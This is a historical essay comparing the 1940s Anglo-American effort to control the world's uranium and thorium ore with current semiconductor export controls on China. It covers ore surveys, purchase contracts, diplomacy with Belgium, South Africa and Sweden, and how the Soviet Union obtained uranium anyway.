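# The 1940s attempt to control the world's uranium, compared with today's semiconductor export controls

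## The two controls and how to judge whether one will last

In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust ("the Trust"), a joint body to buy and control uranium and thorium ores, the raw materials of the atomic bomb. The two governments wanted ore for their own bombs and wanted to deny it to other countries, above all the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union nevertheless tested a bomb in August 1949. Since 2019 the United States and several allies have used export controls to restrict China's access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Export controls legally require sellers to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or services to a foreign buyer.

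Both policies depend on a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few suppliers that they can cut off everyone else. For uranium it was a few rich mines, and for chips it is a few firms. A control can stay in law long after it has stopped holding anyone back, so durability here means how long the control keeps a rival's supply below what the rival needs. Judging that takes a little knowledge of nuclear physics and chip manufacturing.

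### Why a bomb programme needs uranium

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei, and if enough do, the reaction sustains itself. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained to the American public in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that uranium is the only natural substance that can keep such a chain reaction going. They did not expect later science to change this. Thorium cannot sustain a reaction by itself, but a country that already has a fair amount of uranium can use it to turn thorium into bomb material. They therefore reasoned that absolute control of uranium would be enough, and that thorium should be controlled too in case some uranium escaped control.

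About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily when a neutron hits it. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons, so no lump of natural uranium will explode, however large. A bomb programme must therefore either separate out the uranium-235, which is a huge industrial job because the two forms are chemically almost identical, or make plutonium.

Making plutonium requires a reactor but no isotope separation. Builders set natural uranium in a block of graphite, which slows the neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235. Some neutrons from each split continue the chain reaction. Others are absorbed by uranium-238, turning it into uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Operators push the used fuel out of the reactor, and chemists dissolve it and extract the plutonium chemically, which is possible because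 plutonium and uranium are different elements.

A reactor needs a lot of uranium before it produces any plutonium. The first reactor, an experiment in Chicago in 1942, held six tons of uranium metal and 34 tons of uranium oxide and ran at half a watt, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. The three production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were each designed to run at 250,000 kilowatts and each took 200 tons of uranium. Filling all three for the first time took 600 tons, and the operators then needed fresh uranium to replace the fuel they discharged, several tons at a time.

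Buyers measured uranium as uranium oxide (U3O8), which is about 85% uranium by weight. The 200 tons of metal needed to fuel one Hanford reactor would take about 235 tons of oxide, plus whatever the refinery lost. The amount of rock a country must dig depends on the ore grade, the share of the ore's weight that is uranium or uranium oxide. McKelvey (1954), in *Search for Uranium in the United States*, a survey for the US Geological Survey, put high-grade ore at about 0.5% uranium. The American government would buy ore down to 0.1%. If a mine was already digging the rock for something else, such as phosphate, 0.01% might be enough. With perfect recovery, the reactor's fuel would take 40,000 tons of ore at 0.5%, 200,000 tons at 0.1% and two million tons at 0.01%.

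Geologists in 1944 thought uranium was rare because they knew of few rich deposits. Nearly all igneous rock contains traces of uranium, and McKelvey called the potential tonnage there enormous, but few of the common granite-like rocks hold more than 0.002%. *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* (Adamson, 2017) lists the three outstanding deposits the geologists knew of: the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia and the Eldorado mine in northern Canada. All three are veins of the same type, and even in 1954 McKelvey could name no other type of ore that yielded large tonnages at 0.5% or better.

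The belief had evidence behind it, but before the war uranium had little commercial use, and hardly anyone had looked for it except as a source of radium. Barnard and colleagues expected prospectors to find many new sources. They still thought high concentrations occurred only under very special geological conditions, so the area to survey and control would be fairly small. Adamson recounts that by the mid-1950s American geologists had found that exploitable deposits were more varied and widespread than they had supposed, and chemists had learned to process lower-grade ore.

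### How firms make an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The company whose name is on it usually designs the chip and has another company manufacture it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that chips designed by Nvidia supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest.

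Manufacturing happens at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. It builds up the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, repeatedly laying down a film, printing a pattern on it and etching away the unwanted parts. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) gives the Taiwanese firm TSMC 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6% and SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, 5%. These shares cover all chips, old and new. Foundries sort their processes by node, the trade name for a generation of manufacturing, such as 7 nm (nanometres, or billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer generation, though no part of a 7 nm chip has to measure 7 nm.

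The printing step is lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned plate, and its optics shrink the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A standard formula sets the finest repeating lines that it can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

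The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion DUV puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets steeper rays through and raises the aperture to about 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch it can print in one pass is about 36 nm. The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip has a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm. To print that with immersion DUV, the foundry has to build up a single layer in several passes, each adding lines between those of the pass before. This works, but every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment that ruins chips. Chinese firms made their 7 nm chips with DUV machines they had stockpiled before the restrictions, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

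Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) instead uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With the usual aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a limit of about 10 nm, so one pass can replace several. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines commercially. Other ways of drawing very fine lines exist, but CSIS regards EUV as the only method fast enough to mass-produce the most advanced chips.

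A finished processor is of little use for AI unless data reaches it quickly. This requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows three firms sharing the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026: SK Hynix (50%) and Samsung (33%) of South Korea, and Micron (18%) of the United States. No Chinese firm appears in that ranking, although China's CXMT increased its share of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, from 4% to 10% in a single year.

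The last stage is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit. TSMC leads here too, with a process called CoWoS that mounts them side by side on a shared layer with very fine wiring. The market-research firm IDC (2026) reported that TSMC had raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month.

### What each control set out to do

President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the agreement that created the Trust on 13 June 1944. Its main function was to secure control of uranium and thorium outside American and British territory and ensure their development, according to an editors' note to the *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal)*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project and chaired the Trust, put the policy more boldly in December 1945. He wanted "exclusive control of all deposits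 and supplies of raw materials", wherever they lay, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. The committee, which supervised the Trust, approved. The Trust worked mostly by buying, and its chief purchase was the Belgian Congo's ore.

The chip controls work by forbidding sales of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, including EUV machines. The United States leads the controls, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where most of the other key suppliers are, take part to varying degrees. According to CSIS, the controls are meant to keep China behind in computing capacity so that the United States stays dominant at the core of the AI supply chain. The reasoning is that AI progress depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that of these, computing power is the one that requires hardware to be manufactured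 and shipped.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A government may seek control over a scarce input to secure its own supply, to deny a rival any supply, or to keep the rival behind. People tend to treat these goals as one, as officials did in the 1940s.

Much of the Trust's work was securing uranium for the partners themselves. Dividing that uranium set them against each other and did not keep any ore from the Soviet Union. During the war, the committee allocated the Trust's uranium to American weapons production, and British members pointed out that this left Britain with no reserve, according to State Department files. In the talks that ended in 1948, American negotiators wanted more of the available ore for the United States and a smaller stockpile in Britain, according to other State Department papers.

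Travancore, a state in southern India with thorium-bearing sands, was a case of denial. Groves reported that mining there had stopped and that exports were under full control. The Trust had gained no thorium, but no one else could get any either. Many arrangements both secured material for the Trust and denied it to others. In *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*, Spaak (1944) sent for approval a memorandum that promised the Trust about 1,720 tons of uranium oxide and committed Belgium to "effective control" of all the ore in its territories.

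Keeping a rival behind is a more modest goal, since it allows that the rival will get something. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) considered which countries might soon challenge the Trust's dominant position, then wrote that it was impossible to control all the world's uranium and thorium. That same month, he asked the committee to reaffirm the policy of exclusive control. The two statements are barely compatible, if one is read as a forecast and the other as a target, but a control would be judged very differently against each.

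According to CSIS, the chip controls are mainly meant to keep China behind, partly by denying it one item outright, the EUV machine. They don't directly secure any supply, because export controls involve no purchases. What counts as failure depends on the aim. If China makes some older-generation AI chips, a policy of total denial has failed, but a policy of keeping China behind may be working as intended.

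### What a judge of durability has to find out

One test of whether a control will last is how completely the supply has been counted. In December 1945 Groves told the committee that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. That is weaker than evidence that there were none, and the difference matters most in places where the people counting cannot go. Firms that make lithography machines are much easier to count than ore bodies, but machines already delivered and chips that reach China through a third country are harder to track than the firms.

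Judging whether a control will last also means asking who holds the supply, and the answer can vary widely with the definition. By Groves's figures, the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. It controlled only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that someone might develop in ten years or more if cost were no object, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Chip figures vary in the same way. Counterpoint Research gives TSMC three quarters of the foundry market, whereas IDC, which defines the industry more broadly, expects it to have 44% in 2026. Both figures are valid under their own definitions, but anyone judging the control has to know which one bears on the rival's next move.

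It is hard to determine how much a rival needs. Groves assumed that the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project was 100 tons of uranium and thorium, half of what one Hanford reactor held. Whatever the true minimum, a country that reaches it can make plutonium. AI computing power has no obvious threshold, and the amount needed to keep up keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country whose stock of chips stayed the same for two years would end up with about an eleventh of its former share.

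A rival can also make for itself what others won't sell it, which economists call domestic substitution. Cost is often a poor guide to whether it will. Groves thought Soviet ore would stay in the ground unless the Soviet government disregarded production costs completely, but that left open whether it would. The same uncertainty applies to a foundry that prints each layer in several passes and throws away many of its chips. A commercial firm might give up, but a state that wants the chips badly enough can pay for the waste.

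The last thing to judge is the delay, which is the time between when the rival would have reached its goal without the control and when it actually did. Nobody can observe this directly. A shortage of ore delays a bomb only if the programme is waiting for ore. If the reactor isn't ready, or the chemists can't yet extract the plutonium, more uranium wouldn't speed up the work. Similarly, a shortage of chips may not delay an AI developer that is also short of electricity, data or experienced engineers.

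## Surveying and buying the world's uranium

Two years before the Trust existed, Britain already wanted uranium buyers to act together, and at first it was worried about the price. In June 1942 the British high commissioner in Ottawa took two men from Britain's atomic project to see the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Use of Canadian Uranium*, they asked him to acquire a uranium property so that buyers would not compete for the ore. Germany held the Czech mines, and the only other large source they knew of was the Belgian Congo. The Canadian government bought control of the company that owned the Eldorado mine. In 1944 the Trust turned to the Congo's ore and then looked for uranium elsewhere.

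The Trust was a purchasing agent, funded half by the United States and half by Britain and Canada. It could sign contracts, but to forbid anyone to sell, it needed help from the government that controlled the territory where the ore lay, and such governments wanted things in return.

### Counting the ore

To find out what uranium there was to buy, Groves started a secret intelligence programme, the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff searched tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, for reports of uranium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he also sent geologists to oil fields around the world and compiled information on more than fifty countries.

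The project had its office on the 18th floor of the Union Carbide building in New York. On the same floor was the Union Mines Development Corporation, a subsidiary that Union Carbide had formed to buy American ore. Its staff could walk down the hall to ask what the Army needed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Union Mines also had geologists in the field. *Report on Granite Wash District, Henry Mountains Area, Utah* (Coleman and Bryner, 1945) describes the district's rocks, past production and mining conditions, then estimates the ore reserves and explains the calculation.

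Nobody from Murray Hill could do that in the Soviet Union, so the survey there depended on what geologists had already written. Before the war, they had little reason to write about uranium.

The United States also had uranium in mill waste on the Colorado Plateau, which a search for rich mines could easily have missed. Mills there had processed ore for vanadium, a metal that hardens steel, and had thrown out the uranium with the waste. The Army obtained about 2.7 million pounds of uranium oxide from the area, nearly four fifths of the amount promised in the first Congo contract. Most of it came from reprocessing the waste, so someone else had already paid to mine the ore.

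### What Groves's percentages measured

On 3 December 1945 Groves sent the survey's conclusions to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war. He expressed the share that the Trust's side controlled as four percentages, each of a different total.

| What Groves counted | Share controlled | Where that share lay | Where the rest lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of the countries then producing | 97% | Not stated | Not stated |
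| Large, lower-grade uranium deposits ready for early commercial development | 60% | South Africa | Sweden |
| Large, low-grade uranium deposits that might come into use in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% | United States and India | Soviet Union and Argentina |
| World supply of thorium | About 65% | India and Brazil | Not stated |

The 97% is a share of what mines were producing at the time, so it leaves out deposits that nobody had started to mine. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives the figure as 97% of the world's uranium ore, which is a much bigger claim. Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science* reported that Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the Communist physicist who ran France's atomic programme, complained that the United States had a monopoly of the world's "marketable" uranium. His description was closer to the letter's, though he hadn't seen it.

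Groves gave no tonnages for ore in the ground, but a British report of August 1945 allows a rough guess at the equivalent figure. The report, cited in *Uranium politics of gatekeeping* (Asuelime, 2013), a study of Britain's atomic dealings with South Africa, estimated that South Africa and Sweden together had more than twice the Congo's known reserves and more than ten times Canada's. If the South African and Swedish total is set at 100, the Congo had less than 50 and Canada less than 10, for a four-country total of at most 160. On Groves's 60:40 split, South Africa had 60 and Sweden 40. The Congo and Canada would therefore have had at most 38% of the four countries' uranium, and adding South Africa would bring the share to at most 75%.

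This mixes two estimates from different surveys, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, it is far from 97%, and half of the 75% was in South Africa, where the Trust had no contract. Groves carefully credited the South African ore to "the British Empire" and used "the Trust group of nations" for the other percentages. The wartime agreements had left Britain responsible for the Commonwealth outside Canada, and it was still unclear whether Britain could deliver South Africa's ore.

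The least favourable figure, 35%, was for deposits that Groves did not expect to matter for a decade. When the Combined Policy Committee discussed his letter, members heard that the Soviet and Argentine deposits would require a revolution in extraction technique. Groves called Soviet raw materials far inferior to those of the Trust's group. This judgement was about cost and chemistry, since by his own figures the Soviet Union and Argentina had nearly two thirds of the tonnage in this class.

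Groves's minimum working stock of 100 tons was very small compared with the quantities the Trust was buying. The first Belgian contract alone came to about 1,460 tons of uranium, so a rival could have started with about a fifteenth of that amount from another source. Groves conceded that complete control was impossible, and he also warned that his figures were rough and that the picture kept changing.

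He did consider places where nobody had looked properly. He reasoned from geology that prospectors might well find uranium in China, Manchuria or Portuguese West Africa, although he doubted that those countries had the industry to use it. Such reasoning could also raise false hopes. Adamson recounts that a front company for the United States and France prospected in Morocco from 1953 to 1955 and recovered virtually no uranium.

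In the printed letter, Groves named neither Czechoslovakia nor Saxony, the region of eastern Germany then under Soviet occupation, although both would soon supply uranium to the Soviet programme. The omission of Czechoslovakia is more surprising, because its Joachimsthal deposit was one of the three outstanding ones that geologists already knew. Groves may have covered both places in the attached summary of current work, which the State Department did not print. But someone who read only the letter would see two possible challengers in the near future, Russia and perhaps Sweden, and would not learn that Russia might get ore from its neighbours.

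Groves asked for the highest secrecy, including from Americans who might be tempted to profit from the information. The Soviet government learned some of the Trust's business anyway. Donald Maclean, first secretary at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. State Department minutes list a Mr Maclean at the committee's February 1947 meeting, very probably the same man.

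### Buying the Congo's ore

The Trust most needed the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which was closed. In the agreement of 26 September 1944, the United States and Britain promised to help get the materials to reopen and develop it. The mine's owner, Union Minière du Haut Katanga, sold through African Metals Corporation. That company was to deliver the 1,720 tons (3,440,000 pounds) of uranium oxide that Belgium had promised, which held enough uranium to fill a Hanford reactor seven times.

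Belgium also gave the two governments first refusal on all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo until the contract was complete and for ten years after that. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for its own science and industry, but it could use the ore for energy only if the other two governments agreed. In return, Spaak secured a promise that if the United States and Britain ever used the ore to produce energy commercially, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms".

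The Trust had signed two more contracts with African Metals by December 1945. The company insisted on a gold clause, which ties a price to the value of gold so that the buyer cannot pay in devalued currency. American law barred the American negotiators from accepting one, so the parties settled on a gold clause for Britain's half of the price and a 15% premium on the American half. This made the ore 7.5% more expensive at the outset and left only Britain exposed to the risk of devaluation. Britain did devalue the pound in 1949, and the price of gold in pounds rose by 40%. Britain and the United States were supposed to pay equally, so their senior members on the Trust exchanged letters agreeing that the two countries' obligations were equal even if their final payments differed.

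Few people knew about the survey or the purchases, so few could have objected. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to keep the purchases secret and avoid congressional oversight. He used that money to pay for Murray Hill and the Trust's purchases. As a result, Congress could not ask whether the survey was good enough to justify the spending.

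According to State Department minutes, Groves told the committee that the Trust's policy was to extract high-grade ore and bring it under control as early as possible, and that he hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits in ten years. This made sense because a later government in Brussels or the Congo that cancelled the contract still could not sell ore already in an American warehouse.

But the plan would weaken the chokepoint, because the Trust was strongest in rich ore. If Groves emptied Shinkolobwe by about 1955, any country that wanted more uranium after that, including the United States, would depend more on poor ore. Groves thought low-grade deposits might begin to matter at roughly the same time, and the Trust's side had only 35% of those.

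### The price of a secret agreement

Belgium had agreed to treat the deal as a military secret, which became awkward after the war. Paul Libois, a physics professor and Communist senator, publicly asked what was happening to the Congo's uranium. Spaak, by then prime minister, answered that Belgium had made all its uranium available to the Allies during the war and that the agreement was still operating, as Time reported. In August 1949 a later prime minister, Gaston Eyskens, told the Senate that no secret treaty forced Belgium to reserve the Congo's uranium for a foreign power, according to the newspaper report *Disposal Of Congo Uranium Ore* in Papers Past.

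When he said this, Eyskens may have been relying on a distinction between an "agreement" and a "treaty". According to State Department files, American diplomats found that the Belgian foreign minister and ambassador firmly regarded the 1944 deal as the first but not the second. The distinction did not make the deal any easier to defend in Parliament, and by 1951 the Belgian government wanted to publish the substance of the deal.

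Secrecy had also caused trouble over tax. The Congo taxed other exports, but in 1944 officials left the uranium tax undecided because setting one would have drawn attention to the ore. The colony later levied about 100 francs a kilogram. The buyers complained that their taxpayers were paying the tax, while the Belgians said it came out of Union Minière's legitimate profit, according to a Belgian paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

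The two sides discussed this again in 1951. An American negotiator said the contracts made Union Minière responsible for all taxes. Pierre Ryckmans, for Belgium, replied that American taxpayers were therefore not paying the tax. Sir Christopher Steel, for Britain, answered that perhaps the price was so good that the company could afford the tax, according to the Office of the Historian. Probably no one could have won this argument, because a single buyer and a single seller had fixed the price in secret, and there was no market price to show who was really paying.

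By then the Belgians were asking for more than a better price, and had raised the cost of social and economic programmes in the Congo and of strengthening its military defences. According to the Office of the Historian, American officials sympathised with Belgium's wish to reassure its public but thought these requests would only delay a settlement. The Trust still had its ore, but seven years after the original agreement it had not settled the terms with Belgium.

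### When the seller is a government

The catalogue description of Helmreich's *Gathering rare ores* (1986), a history of the purchases from 1943 to 1954, calls them one of the most startling examples of "dollar diplomacy". The label fits a deal with a mining company fairly well, but a government could also ask for secrets or diplomatic support, or keep the ore. In December 1945 Groves asked the committee to note a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium.

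Some governments cooperated readily. Brazil and the United States agreed in July 1945 to control monazite, a sand that contains thorium, and by December the Trust thought it was time to buy some. The Dutch government also agreed to keep its uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The American and British governments each undertook to secure the thorium stocks on their own territory, most of which were in the United States.

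The Trust was trying to get complete control of Portugal's uranium deposits. Groves explained that they were large enough for a country that controlled them to do extensive experimental work. He did not describe them as a major source for the American programme, and the Trust seems to have wanted them at least as much to keep them from other countries as to use them.

In Travancore, monazite exports were already under control by December 1945, but Britain was still negotiating over the deposits. After Indian independence in 1947, the buyers had to deal with a new national government. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the Meeting of the United States Members* (1952) show that Secretary of State Dean Acheson was still reviewing negotiations for Indian monazite in April 1952. The negotiations had produced an agreement to submit three points to the two governments. Two of Groves's four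 percentages had counted India on the Trust's side.

Sweden was harder. Its foreign minister, Östen Undén, made no commitment to the Americans in the summer of 1945 but said his government was ready to control its uranium immediately. He invited American experts to Stockholm, and two officers arrived on 5 August to continue the talks, according to the Office of the Historian. Sweden kept its ore, and four months later Groves still counted the Swedish deposits as outside the Trust's control and named Sweden as a possible challenger.

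The Trust failed to secure Swedish uranium for itself, since it got no right to buy. Keeping the uranium from other countries depended on whether Sweden kept its word on exports, and a neutral country could enforce its own ban as well as the Trust could have enforced a contract. But the Trust could not stop Sweden from working on the ore itself. In 1948 the British embassy in Washington reported that a member of Sweden's atomic energy committee wanted to exchange engineering information on reactors. He had also said that the Swedes had worked out, at least in principle, how to extract uranium from their low-grade shale, according to the Office of the Historian's *The British Embassy to the Department of State*.

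Groves had counted some deposits on the Trust's side without a contract, and the biggest of these were in South Africa. In 1944 Churchill had asked the country's prime minister, Jan Smuts, to survey its uranium, and by the summer of 1945 there were reports of large reserves in the gold ore of the Witwatersrand. Britain's ambassador in Washington suggested bringing them under joint control at once. Officials in London refused, calling the ore "much too valuable a card for the British Commonwealth to throw away", as Asuelime recounts.

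They tried to use that bargaining advantage in Washington in November 1945. Groves demanded that Britain bring all the Commonwealth's uranium and thorium under the Trust, and the British side accepted, hoping to get American technical information in return. Prime Minister Clement Attlee did not ask Smuts for an option on all of South Africa's disposable uranium until afterwards. Smuts replied on 21 December, less than three weeks after Groves's letter counting South Africa's ore as controlled. Smuts said that no government could easily commit itself, even in principle, to an obligation whose implications nobody could foresee.

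British officials were astonished, since Smuts was a great champion of the Commonwealth. But he had good reasons to wait. He did not expect gold production to stay high forever, and uranium might give the mines a second business. Selling directly to the United States would also earn dollars. In May 1946 he assured Britain that the uranium would be available, but he still had not committed to selling any. Nobody seems to have told him about the Commonwealth's special position in the Trust's arrangements, and he saw no reason not to sell some of the ore directly to the Americans.

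The chemistry progressed faster than the diplomacy. Laboratories in the United States, Canada, Britain and South Africa worked together on the gold ore and had an effective extraction process by mid-1947. The Soviet and Argentine deposits were a different problem, and this was not yet the revolution the committee had in mind for them. But it is a warning that ore judged too poor to use can quickly become usable once several governments want it badly enough.

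Smuts promised to cooperate on a deal in 1948, then lost the election that May. In September the new government, under D. F. Malan, asked Washington for support on other matters in return for uranium, apparently with the coming United Nations session in mind. Negotiators reached a tentative basis for a contract in November 1949, but South African ministers promptly made it known that they were dissatisfied. The devaluation of the pound had just made gold more profitable, and they wanted a position like that of Belgium, a major supplier with privileged access to classified information. Asuelime credits the Korean War, which began in 1950, with finally bringing the parties together.

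South African ore contributed nothing to the Trust's supply before the Soviet test of August 1949, and it did not help the Soviet Union either. British officials had assumed from the start that Smuts would not want to sell to anyone but Britain, and with production problems still unsolved there was very little to sell. Groves's 60% figure was a reasonable guess about whose side South Africa would be on, but it was years too early as a measure of what the Trust could obtain.

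Each bargain also affected the next. South Africa had noticed what Belgium received, and Britain had to consider what Belgium and Australia would want if South Africa gained a place in the partners' atomic councils. The United States worried that a high price for South African uranium would make the Belgians ask for more. The Trust could not play its suppliers off against each other because it wanted to buy from all of them.

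### Dividing the ore

During the war, the United States was to receive the uranium needed for weapons, and the Trust was to hold any surplus. According to State Department minutes, the committee settled this on 4 July 1945, at the same Pentagon meeting where Field Marshal Wilson gave Britain's consent to using the bomb against Japan. Japan surrendered six weeks later, ending the wartime justification for the rule.

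That autumn George Harrison, an American official, said he assumed that Britain, which planned to build a reactor, would ask for a new division of the ore. Sir James Chadwick, a British physicist, replied that it was too early to discuss this because his government had not decided its policy on producing fissile material, according to the Office of the Historian.

In April 1946, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* proposed giving Britain and Canada half of all the ore the Trust had received since Japan's surrender, and half of what it would receive for the rest of the year. The British pointed out that this matched how the partners shared the Trust's costs. They also warned that uranium might run short as the American, British and Canadian programmes grew, and suggested looking for ways to use it more economically.

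Officials had realised only the month before that they would soon face a serious shortage if the Congo's output fell before the end of 1947. British negotiators threatened to leave the joint buying arrangements unless they got a substantial quantity in 1946. The threat was strong because the two governments could then have bid against each other for the same Congo ore, which the British had wanted to avoid in Canada in 1942. Britain got a large share of that year's supply, but Asuelime argues that it used up most of its bargaining power to do so.

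Britain had little left to offer in exchange for technical help. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which made it much harder to share atomic information, and in January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb. In 1947 the State Department wanted to suspend most of the wartime agreements but keep the committee and the Trust. According to its records, it did not want to make uranium a condition of aid to Europe, and it agreed that the United States should not offer to link raw materials with information.

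The modus vivendi, the deal the governments reached in early 1948, still came close to making that link. Britain let the United States have all of the Congo's output and Britain's own unallocated stocks. It also gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used atomic bombs, which British officials no longer thought worth much. In return, the United States accepted that Britain would produce fissile material, lifted the restrictions on Britain's industrial use of atomic energy and agreed to share some information.

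The partners did face the uranium shortage that had driven this effort, whether or not the Soviet Union did. In 1950 Britain asked for an interim allocation of 505 tons of uranium oxide, enough to fill two Hanford reactors. American officials decided to consider the request together with longer-term allocations, according to a record of their discussion published by ICAAD, an advocacy group that keeps an archive of nuclear documents.

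## Where the Soviet Union got its uranium

The Soviet Union opened its first atomic laboratory in Moscow in April 1943, with 20 kg of uranium. In July its director, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, asked the government to accumulate 100 tonnes during 1944 and 1945, 5,000 times what the laboratory had started with. (A metric tonne is about 10% heavier than the American ton used in the Trust's contracts.) By the spring of 1944 Kurchatov had finished the theoretical work but could not begin the practical work without uranium, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025).

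By 1949, Germany and Czechoslovakia had supplied about 73% of the natural uranium that the Soviet Union had mined or accumulated, according to Chernyshev (2025). Groves had named neither country in his December 1945 letter.

### What the country could buy or mine during the war

In January 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent asked for more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds through Lend-Lease, the American programme of aid to allies. American officials refused at first because uranium was on a list of critical war materials. Groves intervened to let the sale through. He thought a refusal would hint at the American bomb project, and he hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, puts the Soviet purchases that spring at 10 kg of uranium metal and 300 kg of oxide and nitrate. The sale, which Congress looked into after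 the war, supplied only about 0.3% of what Kurchatov wanted.

The Soviet Union had its own uranium in the mountains around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia. The richest deposit was Taboshar, in what is now Tajikistan. Soviet geologists traced it in 1927 from a radioactive rock in a museum collection, but the mine closed two years later because the radium in its ore cost too much to extract, according to Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021). It produced some ore again from 1934. When Stalin revived atomic research in late 1942, his war cabinet ordered miners back to Taboshar and sent geologists to look for more uranium. They searched through 1943 and 1944 but found no new deposits.

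The Central Asian ore was poor. *Уран для мира* ("Uranium for Peace"), a 2014 history by НП «Висмутяне», an association of former Soviet uranium workers, puts the ore's uranium content at 0.01% to 0.12%. Most of that range is below the American government's 0.1% cutoff for buying ore. *USSR Uranium Raw Material Base* (Laverov, Velichkin and colleagues, 1993) gives a slightly higher range for deposits of Taboshar's type, from hundredths to tenths of a percent. Mellor notes that before the war, extracting uranium from such ore cost ten times as much as producing any other metal.

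The secret police, the NKVD, took over the mines at the end of 1944 and sent in prisoners from its labour camps. During 1945 the workforce at the mines and their building sites grew from 300 to 10,000. The mines produced 14.6 tonnes of uranium that year, according to НП «Висмутяне». Even if the mills had recovered all the uranium in the ore, this would have taken about 12,000 tonnes of rock at the highest ore grade and 146,000 tonnes at the lowest.

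Chernyshev gives only 2 tonnes for 1944 and 7 tonnes for 1945. His figures are for concentrates, the product of the mills, so the difference may be uranium that miners had dug up but the mills had lost or not yet processed. Mellor reports that in the spring of 1945 the NKVD counted 430 tons of available ore. This may be an estimate of the uranium still in the ground. It can hardly mean ordinary rock, because 430 tons of rock at 0.12% would have held only half a tonne of uranium, and Kurchatov already had seven tonnes of oxide. On any of these figures, the mines were far from supplying 100 tonnes.

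### The barrels in Germany

Germany had much more. Over 1,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate were in Belgium when Germany occupied it in 1940, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. The Trust's contracts covered only future shipments from the Congo, so they did not affect Congolese ore already in German warehouses.

American forces tried to keep this material from the Red Army. On 15 March 1945, at Groves's suggestion, 612 bombers destroyed the Auer company's uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. A month later American troops entered Stassfurt, which the Allies had assigned to the Soviet zone. About 1,000 tonnes of uranium compound from Belgium was stored there, and the Americans removed nearly all of it in five or six days.

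They did not get everything, and Soviet teams searching the ruins at Oranienburg found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide. Meanwhile, two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, reasoned that the Germans must have seized Congolese uranium in Belgium, and set off by car to look for it.

At a factory in Berlin that had made gas masks, a bookkeeper directed the physicists Khariton and Kikoin to a building where people had experimented with uranium. Records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but the physicists could not tell where it had gone. They had Soviet counterintelligence arrest the head of the firm's Belgian office, who named the town of Neustadt under interrogation. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they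 found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in a tannery's warehouse, in barrels next to the lead that the tannery used on its hides. Oleynikov tells this story from Kikoin's recollections. НП «Висмутяне» identifies the barrels as part of the Stassfurt cargo, which had got stuck near the boundary between the British and Soviet zones.

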